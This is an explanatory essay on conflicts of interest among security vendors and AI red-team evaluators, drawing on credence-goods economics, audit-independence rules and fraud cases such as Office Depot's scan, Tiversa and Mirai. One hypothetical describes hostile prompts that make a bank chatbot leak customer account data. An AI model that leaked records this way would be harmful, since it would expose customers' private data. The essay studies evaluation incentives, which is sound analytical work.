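# Conflicts of interest among security firms and AI red-team vendors, and how evaluators can be made independent

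## Who finds security risks, who sells the remedy, and what a conflict of interest is

Companies that run computer systems, and now AI systems, often pay outside firms to look for weaknesses in them. Many of these firms also sell protection against those weaknesses. Others depend on income or access from the company whose system they test. Either way, the firm has a stake in the results.

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website and a security firm offers to test it. The firm sends the chatbot 200 hostile prompts, and 50 of them work. In 48 cases the chatbot is rude or talks about subjects the bank has forbidden. In the other two it reveals part of another customer's account record. The firm rates the overall risk "critical" and recommends a filter that it sells for a yearly fee. The filter would have stopped the 48 but not the two leaks, because their cause lies in how the bank connected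 the chatbot to its customer database.

The firm in this story is a security vendor, a company that sells products or services meant to protect computer or AI systems. Its filter is a safeguard, which vendors also call a "guardrail", meaning a product or measure that blocks or detects harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. The bank's managers cannot tell from the report whether the firm used the word "critical" because of how the chatbot behaved or because it hoped to sell the filter.

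### Who does the testing, and who pays

The firm was red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drew on 26 interviews and three public events and found that most red teaming of generative AI follows the same four steps. Someone assembles a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, asks them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the results to fix the faults and test later models. The third step is mostly writing prompts, by hand or with software. Military and security practitioners often object that this leaves out the organisation around the system, which their own red teams would also examine.

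A penetration tester, who does the older version of the job, breaks into networks and software with the owner's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together, rather than only using a checklist to confirm that the documented protections exist. The client usually pays a fixed price or a day rate, regardless of what the tester finds.

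In a bug bounty programme, a company offers a reward to anyone who reports a genuine flaw. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programmes as a business. Google paid out $12 million in one year, according to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025). A bounty is a contingent fee, a payment that depends on what the evaluator finds, so the evaluator has an incentive to make a flaw sound serious. But the company checks the flaw before it pays, which the bank in the story could not easily do.

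Large AI developers also employ their own testers. Microsoft, for example, has an in-house AI red team. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's red-teaming lead, explained that the company recruits outsiders into a Red Teaming Network and brings in specialists, including government AI safety institutes. At the same workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

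Auditors and certifiers have a more formal task. An auditor examines a company's records, practices and claims against requirements set in advance, and reports how far the company meets them. A certifier states that a product or organisation meets such requirements. The company under examination normally pays the auditor or certifier. Funding is more mixed in AI, where Brundage and colleagues found that the organisations that assess AI systems rely on both philanthropy and payments from the leading AI companies, while taxpayers fund the government institutes.

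Sellers of safeguards typically charge a subscription or a price per use. Their income lasts as long as customers believe the risk is worth paying to reduce. A firm can do several of these jobs at once, and the bank's tester did two.

### First, second and third party

Testers are usually classified by their relation to what they test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, calls an assessment first-party when the product's provider carries it out. Investors in the product and people who promote it also count as first parties. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. A third-party evaluator neither made the system nor is buying it.

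A contractor hired by the company is harder to classify. ISO/IEC counts a consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control, even if the consultant belongs to another firm. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how AI auditing might be organised, says that the way a hired consultant is paid may disqualify the work as external oversight, even though some people would call the consultant a third party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts an outside contractor's evaluation as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

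AI researchers use these terms even more loosely. Longpre classes both the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI's Red Teaming Network as "second party", between a company's own staff and the public. Under ISO/IEC's control test, the network's work would be first-party if OpenAI directs it. Readers therefore learn little from the label "third-party evaluation" unless they also know who controlled the work and who paid for it.

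Even a strict reading of these categories does not capture the bank's problem. The security firm did not build the chatbot and does not plan to use it, so if it also sets its own methods and writes its own conclusions, it qualifies as a third party. But it may still lack impartiality, which ISO/IEC define separately from independence. They define independence as freedom from the control or authority of someone else, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which they explain as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A vendor that sells a filter can be wholly independent of the bank without being impartial about the bank's chatbot.

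### Conflict of interest, biased judgement and fraud

A person or firm has a conflict of interest when it owes others an honest judgement but stands to gain from judging a particular way. Medicine, which has long had ties to drug companies, has worked out this idea in detail. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* divides a conflict into a primary interest, which the professional has a duty to serve, a secondary interest, such as money or advancement, and circumstances that create a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence the professional's judgement. For a security tester, the primary interest is an accurate report. The secondary interest might be a sale or next year's contract, both of which are legitimate things to want.

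On this account, a conflict of interest is part of the situation, whether or not anyone gives in to it. At the bank, it existed before the firm wrote its first prompt.

A conflict of interest may or may not lead to biased judgement. For example, the tester might count rude replies as security failures because the filter is good at stopping them. The tester may do this without noticing; the National Academies cite research suggesting that people can be influenced without being conscious of it, and that even small gifts may sway decisions. Fraud requires knowledge, as when a tester reports account leaks that they know never happened. The Academies hold that once a secondary interest has actually distorted a professional's judgement, the main problem is no longer the conflict. It may then be malpractice, scientific misconduct or a kickback, which call for quite different procedures.

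The bank can check the finding by sending the two leaking prompts again. If the account data comes out a second time, the leak is real, no matter who profits from its discovery. The "critical" rating is harder to check because it depends on the tester's judgment of how much each failure matters. The National Academies say undue influence is more likely when a professional has more discretion, when the gain is larger, and when the relationship is longer and closer. The rating involves more discretion than the leak, so it deserves more suspicion. It could still be correct, since two exposed customer records might well justify "critical" on their own. Even then, the firm's filter would be the wrong remedy, because it does nothing to stop the leaks.

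The Academies take seriously but reject a common reply to accusations of conflict of interest, that others should judge the work and leave the finances alone. Most people who rely on professional work cannot judge it, they argue, and those who can may only manage it after the damage has occurred. A bank with the staff to re-examine all 50 failures, for example, would have had less need of the firm in the first place. Motives are even harder to establish. People may also refuse to believe sound findings when the finder so obviously profits.

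### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing has the same difficulty, and its rules require two kinds of independence. The US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), is meant to ensure that auditors are independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". It restricts financial, employment and business ties with clients, as well as some of the other services auditors may sell them. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which nothing improper influences the auditor. Independence in appearance depends on what an outsider would conclude, and IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international ethics code for accountants, defines that outsider as a reasonable and informed third party.

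In *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives the example of someone enrolled in a federal small-business loan programme, who should not audit that programme. That person may be fair, but readers of the audit could not know it. GAO asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks.

The SEC (2022), the American securities regulator, adds that avoiding every relationship on the prohibited list is necessary but not enough, because the test is how the whole arrangement would look to a reasonable investor.

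The National Academies are wary of describing conflicts of interest in terms of appearances. If a policy contrasts "perceived" conflicts with "actual" ones, readers will infer that a conflict is harmless until it sways someone's judgment. Such a policy also lets people who don't know the facts cast suspicion on people who have done nothing wrong. The accountants' version mostly avoids this second problem because its hypothetical observer must be informed as well as reasonable.

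### The two directions of bias

A stake in the result can push a report either way. Overstatement is reporting more risk than there is, and leniency is reporting less.

| Bias | Who has reason to lean this way | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | A tester that sells the remedy | The buyer, who pays for protection it does not need |
| Leniency | A tester that relies on the tested company for payment or access | Users and the public, who live with flaws that nobody fixes |

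Security firms can gain from overstating risks because frightened customers buy more. Evaluators can also have a reason to be lenient, even when the fee is the same whatever they find, because they may suspect that a client will not rehire them after a harsh report. Refusing payment does not remove the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and that evaluators need their cooperation to see future models, which puts evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise that access. An example from IFAC shows more explicit pressure in accounting, where the chief executive of an important client threatens to fire the audit firm if it takes extra time to examine some overseas transactions.

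The same firm can have reason to find many failures in its first test and few in its second. Suppose the bank buys the filter and, a year later, asks the firm to test the chatbot again. A long list of failures would now count against the firm's own product just as the subscription comes up for renewal. IFAC's guide calls this a self-review threat and gives the example of an audit firm whose advisory arm had consulted on expansion plans that now bear on the audit.

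The two pressures won't necessarily cancel out, because they can act on different flaws within the same report. The bank's tester gains by emphasizing the 48 failures that its filter stops, but gains nothing by emphasizing the two it doesn't stop, which should worry the bank most.

### Why sellers do so much of the testing

People take security advice from vendors with something to sell mainly because those vendors know things other people don't. A vendor's product sits on its customers' machines, or between a chatbot and its users, so it records real attacks that a university researcher would never see. Product revenue pays for research teams, which produce much of the public information about new attacks. Some of the tools are also free. Microsoft's red team, for example, released PyRIT, its software for red teaming generative AI, as open source.

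Experts without a commercial tie are scarce. Around the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test the most capable AI systems probably had a few hundred staff in total. Many other experts own shares in the AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading its audit, but would let them help if they disclose their stake, because excluding them all might leave too few qualified auditors.

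The workshop that Stanford HAI reported on gives some idea of what a stricter rule would lose. It was about independent evaluation, and its speakers included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, argued that vulnerabilities are unavoidable in any system and that the best anyone can do is prepare for them. Ellis has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells bug bounties, but most security engineers share it. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, said that secure development practices would have eliminated about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Both can be right, but a company that acted only on Ellis's view would spend its money on finding flaws, while one that had also heard McIlvenny's might spend some of it on writing better software.

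Medicine sometimes permits a conflict for much the same reason. The National Academies say a hospital may let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help develop the product and design an early trial, if the work can't be done safely without the scientist and the hospital has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. They regard such cases as exceptions, but in security testing such conflicts are routine.

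## Why a seller of remedies has reason to overstate the problem

Suppose the bank buys the filter, and a year later its chatbot is polite and no customer has complained. The bank's managers don't know whether they needed the filter, because a cheap change to the chatbot's instructions might have worked as well. Economists call a good or service a credence good when its buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), with repairs as a typical example. A driver whose car runs well after a repair may never learn whether the old part was faulty, whereas a shopper can try on a coat before paying and can judge a wine after opening it.

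Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, combined much of the later theory in one model. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one. A cheap treatment solves only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment solves both. Only the seller can find out which problem the customer has.

The seller can cheat by providing the expensive treatment for a minor problem (overtreatment), providing the cheap treatment for a major one (undertreatment), or providing the cheap treatment where it is enough but billing for the expensive one (overcharging). In car repair, for example, customers notice undertreatment because the car still won't start, but after overtreatment or overcharging it runs as it would after an honest repair.

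The filter the bank bought was overtreatment for the rude replies and undertreatment for the leaks. Overcharging would have been, for example, billing the bank for three weeks of expert testing when the firm had only run an automatic scan overnight.

A seller who can bill for expensive work without doing it has no reason to do unnecessary work, because overcharging is more profitable than overtreatment. Once customers can check what they received, as the bank can check that the filter is running, the seller is tempted to overtreat instead. The difference in profit is smaller for software, because one more copy costs the vendor very little.

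### What keeps a seller honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that honesty can be the most profitable policy for sellers who know more than their customers, depending on what customers can prove and how sellers set their prices.

In their model, liability prevents a seller from providing a treatment too weak for the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability lets customers check which treatment they received, which rules out overcharging. A mechanic who hands over the broken part provides some verifiability. But neither condition stops a mechanic from fitting a new engine to a car that only needed oil, since the car runs and the engine really is new. Only the mechanic's prices can remove the incentive to do this.

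Suppose a security firm can fix a chatbot in either of two ways. Changing the settings costs the firm £5,000 and sells for £8,000, a margin of £3,000. Installing and supporting a filter costs it £10,000 and sells for £33,000, a margin of £23,000. The firm earns £20,000 more whenever it recommends the filter. If it sold the filter for £13,000, it would earn £3,000 either way and could simply recommend what the customer needs. The prices that produce honesty in the model depend on the other two conditions:

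| What protects the customer | Prices that keep the seller honest |
|---|---|
| Liability only | One price for every treatment |
| Verifiability only | The same margin on every treatment |
| Both | A margin on the expensive treatment no larger than on the cheap one |
| Neither | None: the seller always provides the cheap treatment, or customers stay away |

A seller who charges the same price for every treatment gains nothing by exaggerating the problem and uses the cheapest treatment that works. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this with American health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed fee. Patients complain that these organisations give them too little care, and some have obtained relief from liability. Without liability, a fixed fee replaces the incentive to overtreat with an incentive to undertreat.

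The model also assumes that customers know the seller's costs and can work out from the price list what the seller will recommend. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this a very strong assumption. Few buyers of a security product know what it costs to supply.

Software vendors also have trouble offering equal margins, because most of the price of an extra licence is margin, while most of the price of an engineer's day is the engineer's pay. In the model in *Credence goods and fraudulent experts* (Emons, 1997), fully booked experts can be honest because an unnecessary repair takes time from another paying customer, but experts with idle time overtreat unless repairs earn them nothing. A consultancy may be fully booked, but a software company can nearly always serve one more customer, so its position is closer to that of the experts with idle time.

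Laboratory evidence supports only part of the theory. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had participants trade as sellers and customers under different rules. They found that liability made the market work much better, while verifiability made little difference. This is a problem for buyers of security products, who can usually confirm that a product is installed but have much more difficulty holding the seller liable.

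A cheap second opinion also protects customers. *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) models a market in which some experts specialise in minor repairs. These experts gain nothing by inventing a major problem, because the customer would take the major repair elsewhere. Customers therefore visit one of them first and go to a more expensive expert only if they have to, as some car owners try a backyard garage before the certified dealer.

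This works only if a second diagnosis is cheap. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version of the model, it must cost less than the difference in cost between the two treatments times the share of customers with minor problems. If the difference is £5,000 and 70% of the security firm's customers have minor problems, the limit is £3,500. A fresh test of a bank's chatbot could easily cost more than that. Wolinsky found that when another diagnosis is expensive, experts are more likely to stay honest to protect their reputation.

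### When overstating pays

When these protections are weak, a vendor's incentive depends on three quantities. Let *m* be the extra margin from selling the expensive remedy instead of the cheap one, *q* the chance that someone exposes the exaggeration, and *L* the vendor's loss if that happens, including refunds, cancelled contracts and legal claims. Overstating the problem pays when

*m* > *q* × *L*

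For the firm with the filter, *m* is £20,000. If *q* is 5% and *L* is £200,000, the expected loss is £10,000, so each false alarm brings an expected profit of £10,000. Overstating becomes unprofitable if *L* rises above £400,000 or *q* rises above 10%, with the other unchanged.

Equal margins reduce *m* to zero, and cheap second opinions raise *q*. Ordinary liability for failed repairs adds little to *L*, because an overtreated customer has no failed repair to complain about.

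Some vendors will be honest even when lying would be profitable, and others may exaggerate without calculating what they gain. A firm that readily rates flaws as severe will sell more filters than a stricter competitor, and may take its sales as evidence that its ratings are correct.

Suppose the vendor tests 100 customers, of whom 30 have a serious flaw and 70 have a minor one. It correctly reports all 30 serious flaws but also calls 42 of the minor ones (60%) serious. Only 30 of its 72 "serious" reports, or 42%, are then correct. Each customer had a 30% chance of a serious flaw before the test, so a customer learns very little from a "serious" report. The 28 customers told that their flaw is minor can fully rely on that result, because the vendor reported every serious flaw as serious.

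The 42 false alarms add £420,000 to the vendor's expected profit. The vendor could make more by calling every flaw serious, but only if *q* stayed the same, and customers would probably become suspicious of a tester that never cleared anyone. Darby and Karni expected a firm to increase its fraud "up to the point where the expected marginal profit is zero".

False alarms can also hurt customers whose flaws really are serious. The filter costs £25,000 more than the change of settings. Suppose it saves a customer with a serious flaw £50,000 and gives the others no extra benefit. A customer who trusted the vendor would buy it, but one who knew that only 42% of the flaws the vendor called serious really were would expect to save about £21,000 by spending £25,000, and would refuse. If all 72 customers reasoned this way, the 30 who needed the filter would go without.

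An accurate second opinion would be worth about £10,400 to such a customer, because it would identify the 42% of cases in which paying £25,000 saves £50,000. The second tester could start from the first firm's list of failures, which should be cheaper than testing from scratch. But customers can't easily tell how carefully an expert has looked. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, found that price competition reduces the effort experts put into a diagnosis, enough that limiting that competition would increase welfare.

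### Undercover customers in repair shops and taxis

Economists have measured cheating in other trades by sending in undercover customers whose needs they already knew. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) sent such customers to 61 Austrian computer repair shops for *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*. Every computer had the same planted fault, a bad memory module, and every customer followed the same script, except that half said insurance would cover the repair.

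Computer repair shops charged an average of about €70 when the customer had no insurance and 80% more when they knew an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. The difference came mainly from overtreatment, which meant replacing parts that didn't need it, and overcharging, which meant billing for more time than they worked. When the researchers later surveyed 15 repair shops, most chose the explanation that insured customers worry less about the cost.

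Since the fault was always the same, the insured customers can't have needed more work. A few shops recommended replacing the whole machine, but Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) notes that this was about equally common in both groups. The 80% measures only the effect of insurance, and uninsured customers may have paid for unnecessary work too.

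Taxi drivers in Athens cheated passengers in different ways depending on what they thought the passengers knew. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) varied how familiar their undercover passengers seemed with the city and its fares, and how wealthy they appeared. Drivers took passengers who didn't know the best route on significantly longer detours, which is overtreatment. Passengers who didn't know the fare system were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill, which is overcharging. Apparent wealth seemed to make no difference, although an earlier version of the paper had suggested that richer passengers suffered more fraud. The finding about knowledge appears in both versions, so it is safer to rely on.

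*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, describes a second Athens experiment, in which some passengers mentioned that someone else would pay the fare. Drivers were more likely to overcharge these passengers, who had done nothing to ask for a more expensive ride.

A manager who buys security with an employer's money is in a similar position to the insured customer. But companies have purchasing departments and may buy from the same vendor for years, while a taxi driver will probably never see a tourist again. Applying the 80% figure to security testing would therefore be a mistake. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on security vendors by giving many of them identical systems with a known minor flaw and telling only some that the buyer had a large budget.

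Older evidence from medicine also suggests that the customer's knowledge matters. Emons cites a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino in which ordinary patients had 33% more of the seven most important operations than doctors and their families did. Doctors might be more reluctant to have surgery, but lawyers' families had about as few operations, which suggests that surgeons may also have been more careful with patients who knew how to sue.

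### Warnings that no observation can refute

The chance of exposure, *q*, depends on whether anyone can show that a warning was wrong. This is unusually hard in computer security, and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A successful attack proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Events can therefore confirm the warning "you will be breached", but can never refute it unless it gives a date.

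The claim that a company needs a particular product to be secure is also impossible to refute. Refuting it would require finding a company that is secure without the product, and no observation can identify one. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but an advocate of longer passwords could still say he had been lucky.

A vendor might make the weaker claim that its product improves security. If companies with and without the product suffer equally many attacks, the vendor can say that the product is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, or that attackers have for now found an easier way in. If the attack is rare enough, the vendor can also point out that the comparison would need millions of users to show a difference.

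Herley concludes that a new attack can add a measure to the list of things people must do for security, but no evidence can remove one. He applies this to the advice to use a different password for every account. Remembering reasonably strong random passwords for 100 accounts would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

If Herley is right, *q* is close to zero for a vendor's general predictions. If nothing happens, the filter appears to have worked for a bank that bought it, and a bank that declined it may just have been lucky so far. If *q* is 0.5% instead of 5%, overstating stays profitable until *L* exceeds £4 million. By contrast, a tester that declares a chatbot safe may have to explain that verdict after the next leak. Even testers with nothing to sell therefore have some reason to err on the side of alarm, though being paid by the client can lead them to understate the risk.

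The argument does not apply to specific flaws like the leaks, which the bank can test for even if they appear only occasionally. Suppose the firm says that a prompt causes a leak at least 5% of the time. The bank can enter the prompt 200 times. If the firm is right and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no leak is at most about 1 in 28,000. The bank can also run the leaking prompts with the filter switched on. One leak would disprove the claim that the filter is sufficient to stop them, and Herley agrees that observation can refute claims that a measure is sufficient.

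Herley proposes that people who recommend a measure say under what conditions it should make a visible difference. If the conditions hold and nobody sees a difference, the claim was false. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because the vendor can always say that no attacker has been motivated enough yet. A prediction that one in ten banks without the filter will leak account data within a year could be tested with enough banks, although no single bank could test it.

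*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more optimistic about this difficulty. It argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do, even though nothing guarantees that researchers will ever reach the truth. This describes well how engineers learn that a protection is too weak, but it is less help to a buyer who suspects that a protection is unnecessary, because a successful attack is never evidence of that.

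The vendor that tested 100 customers reported only real flaws, but it exaggerated how serious 42 of them were. A flaw's seriousness depends partly on whether attackers will find it and how much damage will follow.

### The case for buying the test and the remedy together

Emons describes separating diagnosis from treatment as perhaps the simplest way to ensure honesty, as when one person prescribes a drug and another dispenses it. A tester that sells no remedy has no reason to recommend an unnecessary one, unless it has a secret arrangement with the seller. Many customers still buy testing and remedies from the same firm, often for good reasons.

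The firm that finds a fault may already know most of what it needs to repair it. Darby and Karni observed that it is easier to repair a transmission while it is open for inspection than to reassemble it and start again elsewhere. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think that having one provider do both the diagnosis and the treatment saves a lot of work in surgery, but not in prescribing and preparing drugs. In security, repairing the connection between the bank's chatbot and its customer database is like surgery, because it takes detailed knowledge of the system, which the tester has just gained. The filter is more like a drug, because it is a standard product that another company could install from a written report.

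A single contract also saves money, because a separate repair firm would charge to learn each customer's system. On the earlier figures, if the 42 customers with false alarms all buy the filter, they waste £25,000 each, or £1.05 million in total, which averages £10,500 across all 100 customers. Customers as a group therefore do better with the vendor that exaggerates if this charge would be more than £10,500 each, and better with separate firms if it would be less. A single contract also makes it clear whom to blame if the repair fails, whereas two firms can blame each other.

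*Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good under Limited Liability* (Bester and Ouyang, 2017) gives some theoretical support for separating diagnosis from treatment. In its model, the customer can't observe what the expert does or impose a financial penalty for cheating. Even the best contract then leads to undertreatment, and customers gain when different experts diagnose and treat. Security customers are in much the same position if their contract limits what the vendor has to pay when something goes wrong.

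Defenders of joint sale also say that a firm hoping for repeat business would lose by cheating. There is some evidence for this from German garages. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) found that garages had more incentive to overcharge when they cared little about their reputation, and less when they faced more competition. In the laboratory, however, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that letting sellers build a reputation made little difference.

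Concern for reputation discourages a seller from cheating customers only if they find out about it. A vendor that misses a serious flaw may lose its reputation after the next attack, but one that sells an unnecessary filter has a satisfied customer who may recommend it to others. Reputation therefore discourages cheating most where customers have their own security staff, check the vendor's findings and compare their experiences with each other.

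Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to models by Jeffrey Ely, Juuso Välimäki and others in which concern for reputation does harm by making honest sellers less useful. A mechanic who fears looking like a cheat may avoid recommending a new engine to a customer who needs one. For the same reason, a security firm worried about seeming to sell fear might play down a serious flaw.

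## Cybersecurity firms that profited from false, inflated or true warnings

The evidence on security firms comes from individual cases and from analyses of the figures the firms publish. Nobody has sent undercover customers to a large sample of security vendors, as economists did with repair shops and taxis. Most of the cases come from court and regulatory files, so they involve firms that were caught. They show how the conduct works and how long it can last, but not how common it is.

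### Dangers that sellers invented or caused

From about 2009 until late 2016, customers of the American office-supply chain Office Depot could bring in a computer for a free check-up. An employee ran PC Health Check, a program from the software company Support.com. Its first screen asked whether the computer had frequent pop-ups, recent slowness, virus warnings or frequent crashes. The program then appeared to scan the machine. If the customer had ticked even one box, it reported symptoms of malware and recommended repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.

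The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019) alleged that the malware result of Office Depot's scan depended entirely on whether symptom boxes were ticked beforehand, not on the state of the computer. Support.com's staff did the repairs remotely, and the two companies split the proceeds. According to the FTC, Office Depot told its employees to turn at least half of all scans into sales and paid extra commission to those who met their weekly goals.

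Some of these customers probably did have malware, since pop-ups and virus warnings can be signs of it. The report was right about them by luck, but it gave customers no information beyond what they had just told the program.

In 2012 a worker at OfficeMax, a chain that used the same program and later merged with Office Depot, told corporate managers that the software reported malware symptoms on computers that had nothing wrong with them. The company kept using the program for four more years, until a Seattle television station reported that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers. That test worked, like the economists' experiments with planted faults, because someone already knew what condition the machine should be in.

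In 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million and Support.com $10 million, which the FTC intended to use for refunds. Neither company admitted or denied the allegations, the Miami Herald reported, so no court ruled on them. It is unclear whether the settlement cost the companies more than they had gained. The FTC said the deception led customers to buy "millions of dollars' worth" of services, and that Support.com had received tens of millions in revenue from Office Depot.

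The data security company Tiversa, which searched file-sharing networks for confidential documents, found a real leak at LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In February 2008 it downloaded a 1,718-page file from the lab containing the personal details of 9,300 people, including social security numbers and codes for laboratory tests. The file was exposed because LabMD's billing manager had LimeWire, a program for swapping music and videos, on her work computer and was sharing her documents folder with everyone on its network.

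According to Judge Tjoflat (2018) in *LABMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tiversa pressed LabMD for about two months in mid-2008 to buy its clean-up services, falsely claiming that it continued to see people searching for LabMD's file and downloading copies. The administrative judge who first heard the case called such statements Tiversa's "usual sales pitch". LabMD removed LimeWire, refused the services and told Tiversa to contact its lawyer.

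The file reached the FTC the following year. The agency wanted information about companies with weak data security, but Tiversa was discussing its own sale and didn't want to receive a formal demand. Tiversa created an entity called The Privacy Institute, which received the demand and handed over the file. In 2013 the FTC brought a case against LabMD for failing to protect its patients' data.

Two years later a former Tiversa analyst, Richard Wallace, testified under immunity. He said he had doctored Tiversa's records so that the file seemed to have spread to other computers, including some belonging to known identity thieves. He also said Tiversa's chief executive, Robert Boback, had wanted LabMD reported to the FTC because it refused to buy from Tiversa. Boback denied wrongdoing, but the administrative judge believed Wallace. The judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that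 LabMD's security failings had caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.

In July 2016 the FTC's commissioners overruled the administrative judge. They concluded that the disclosure itself had harmed patients' privacy, and that leaving the file open to a network with millions of users was likely to cause substantial injury. LabMD appealed, and in June 2018 the appeals court threw out the FTC's order because it required LabMD to build a reasonable security programme without identifying a specific unfair practice to stop. The court did not rule on whether LabMD's security had been adequate or on Tiversa's conduct.

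By then, ten years after turning Tiversa down, LabMD no longer operated as a laboratory. The leak was real, though LabMD's supporters often tell the story as if Tiversa had made it up. In related litigation, another federal appeals court called the leak an "undisputed data security breach", according to the legal software company Relativity. Tiversa lied about how far the file had spread, a claim that LabMD couldn't check and that made a paid clean-up seem necessary. Removing LimeWire stopped the leak at almost no cost.

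Tiversa also influenced what researchers wrote about such leaks. It gave LabMD's file to a Dartmouth College professor, who published an article on data security in health care in February 2009. Tjoflat notes that Tiversa was a "research partner" for the article, meaning it searched for relevant files and supplied them. The professor did not pass LabMD's file on, and the files may well have been authentic, but the company finding the evidence for the study also sold remedies for leaks.

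In the third case, the sellers caused the danger themselves. Paras Jha and Josiah White founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers send traffic to a website or network at once until it stops responding. They were also two of the three creators of Mirai, malware that took control of hundreds of thousands of poorly secured cameras, routers and video recorders and used them for these attacks. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, the two men would attack an organisation and then either demand money to stop or try to sell it protection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) put the reported ransom at two bitcoins.

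Jha also repeatedly attacked the network of Rutgers University, where he was a student, between November 2014 and September 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, the attacks sometimes took down the portal students used to hand in their work for days at a time. During the attacks, someone using several nicknames taunted the university online and urged it to spend money on DDoS protection. In December 2017, Jha pleaded guilty to the Rutgers attacks, and he, White and a third man pleaded guilty over Mirai. Courts later sentenced all three to probation and community service. Jha also received six months of home confinement and was ordered to pay $8.6 million in restitution for the Rutgers attacks.

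The prosecutors' announcement covers the attacks but not ProTraf, so the account of the sales pitches comes mainly from Krebs's reporting. Krebs had a grievance, because Mirai had knocked his site offline for days in September 2016. Four months later he named Jha and White as its likely authors, and both later pleaded guilty to creating it.

Buyers who checked only whether the danger was real would have caught Office Depot but not ProTraf, whose targets were under attack and needed protection. These buyers would have mistaken ProTraf's knowledge of the attacks for expertise.

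### Statistics that made a threat look larger

Fraud of this kind is a crime or at least a breach of consumer law, but publishing a bad statistic is usually legal, and the statistic can reach far more people.

In April 2025 Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that 80.83% of 2,811 recorded incidents of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, came from groups that used AI. Michael Siegel directs the centre and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them co-founded it.

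A reader might expect the authors to have looked for traces of AI in each of the 2,811 attacks. Instead they classified eight groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups:

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 |
| RansomHub | 548 |
| Akira | 314 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 |
| BlackBasta | 155 |
| Cactus | 93 |
| DragonForce | 84 |
| Funksec | 74 |
| Total | 2,272 |

Dividing 2,272 by 2,811 gives 80.83%. Under this method, a LockBit attack counts as an AI attack even if the attackers used only a stolen password.

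The 2,811 "total recorded ransomware events" also appear to include only attacks by ten groups that the paper associates with AI, leaving out every other group. A later table of these ten lists the same eight groups and two more, Play with 340 incidents in 2024 and Medusa with 199. Adding those 539 to the 2,272 gives exactly 2,811. If so, the 80.83% is the eight groups' share of attacks by the ten, and it doesn't measure how much ransomware involves AI. Counting all ten as users of AI, as the table's heading suggests, would have made the figure 100%.

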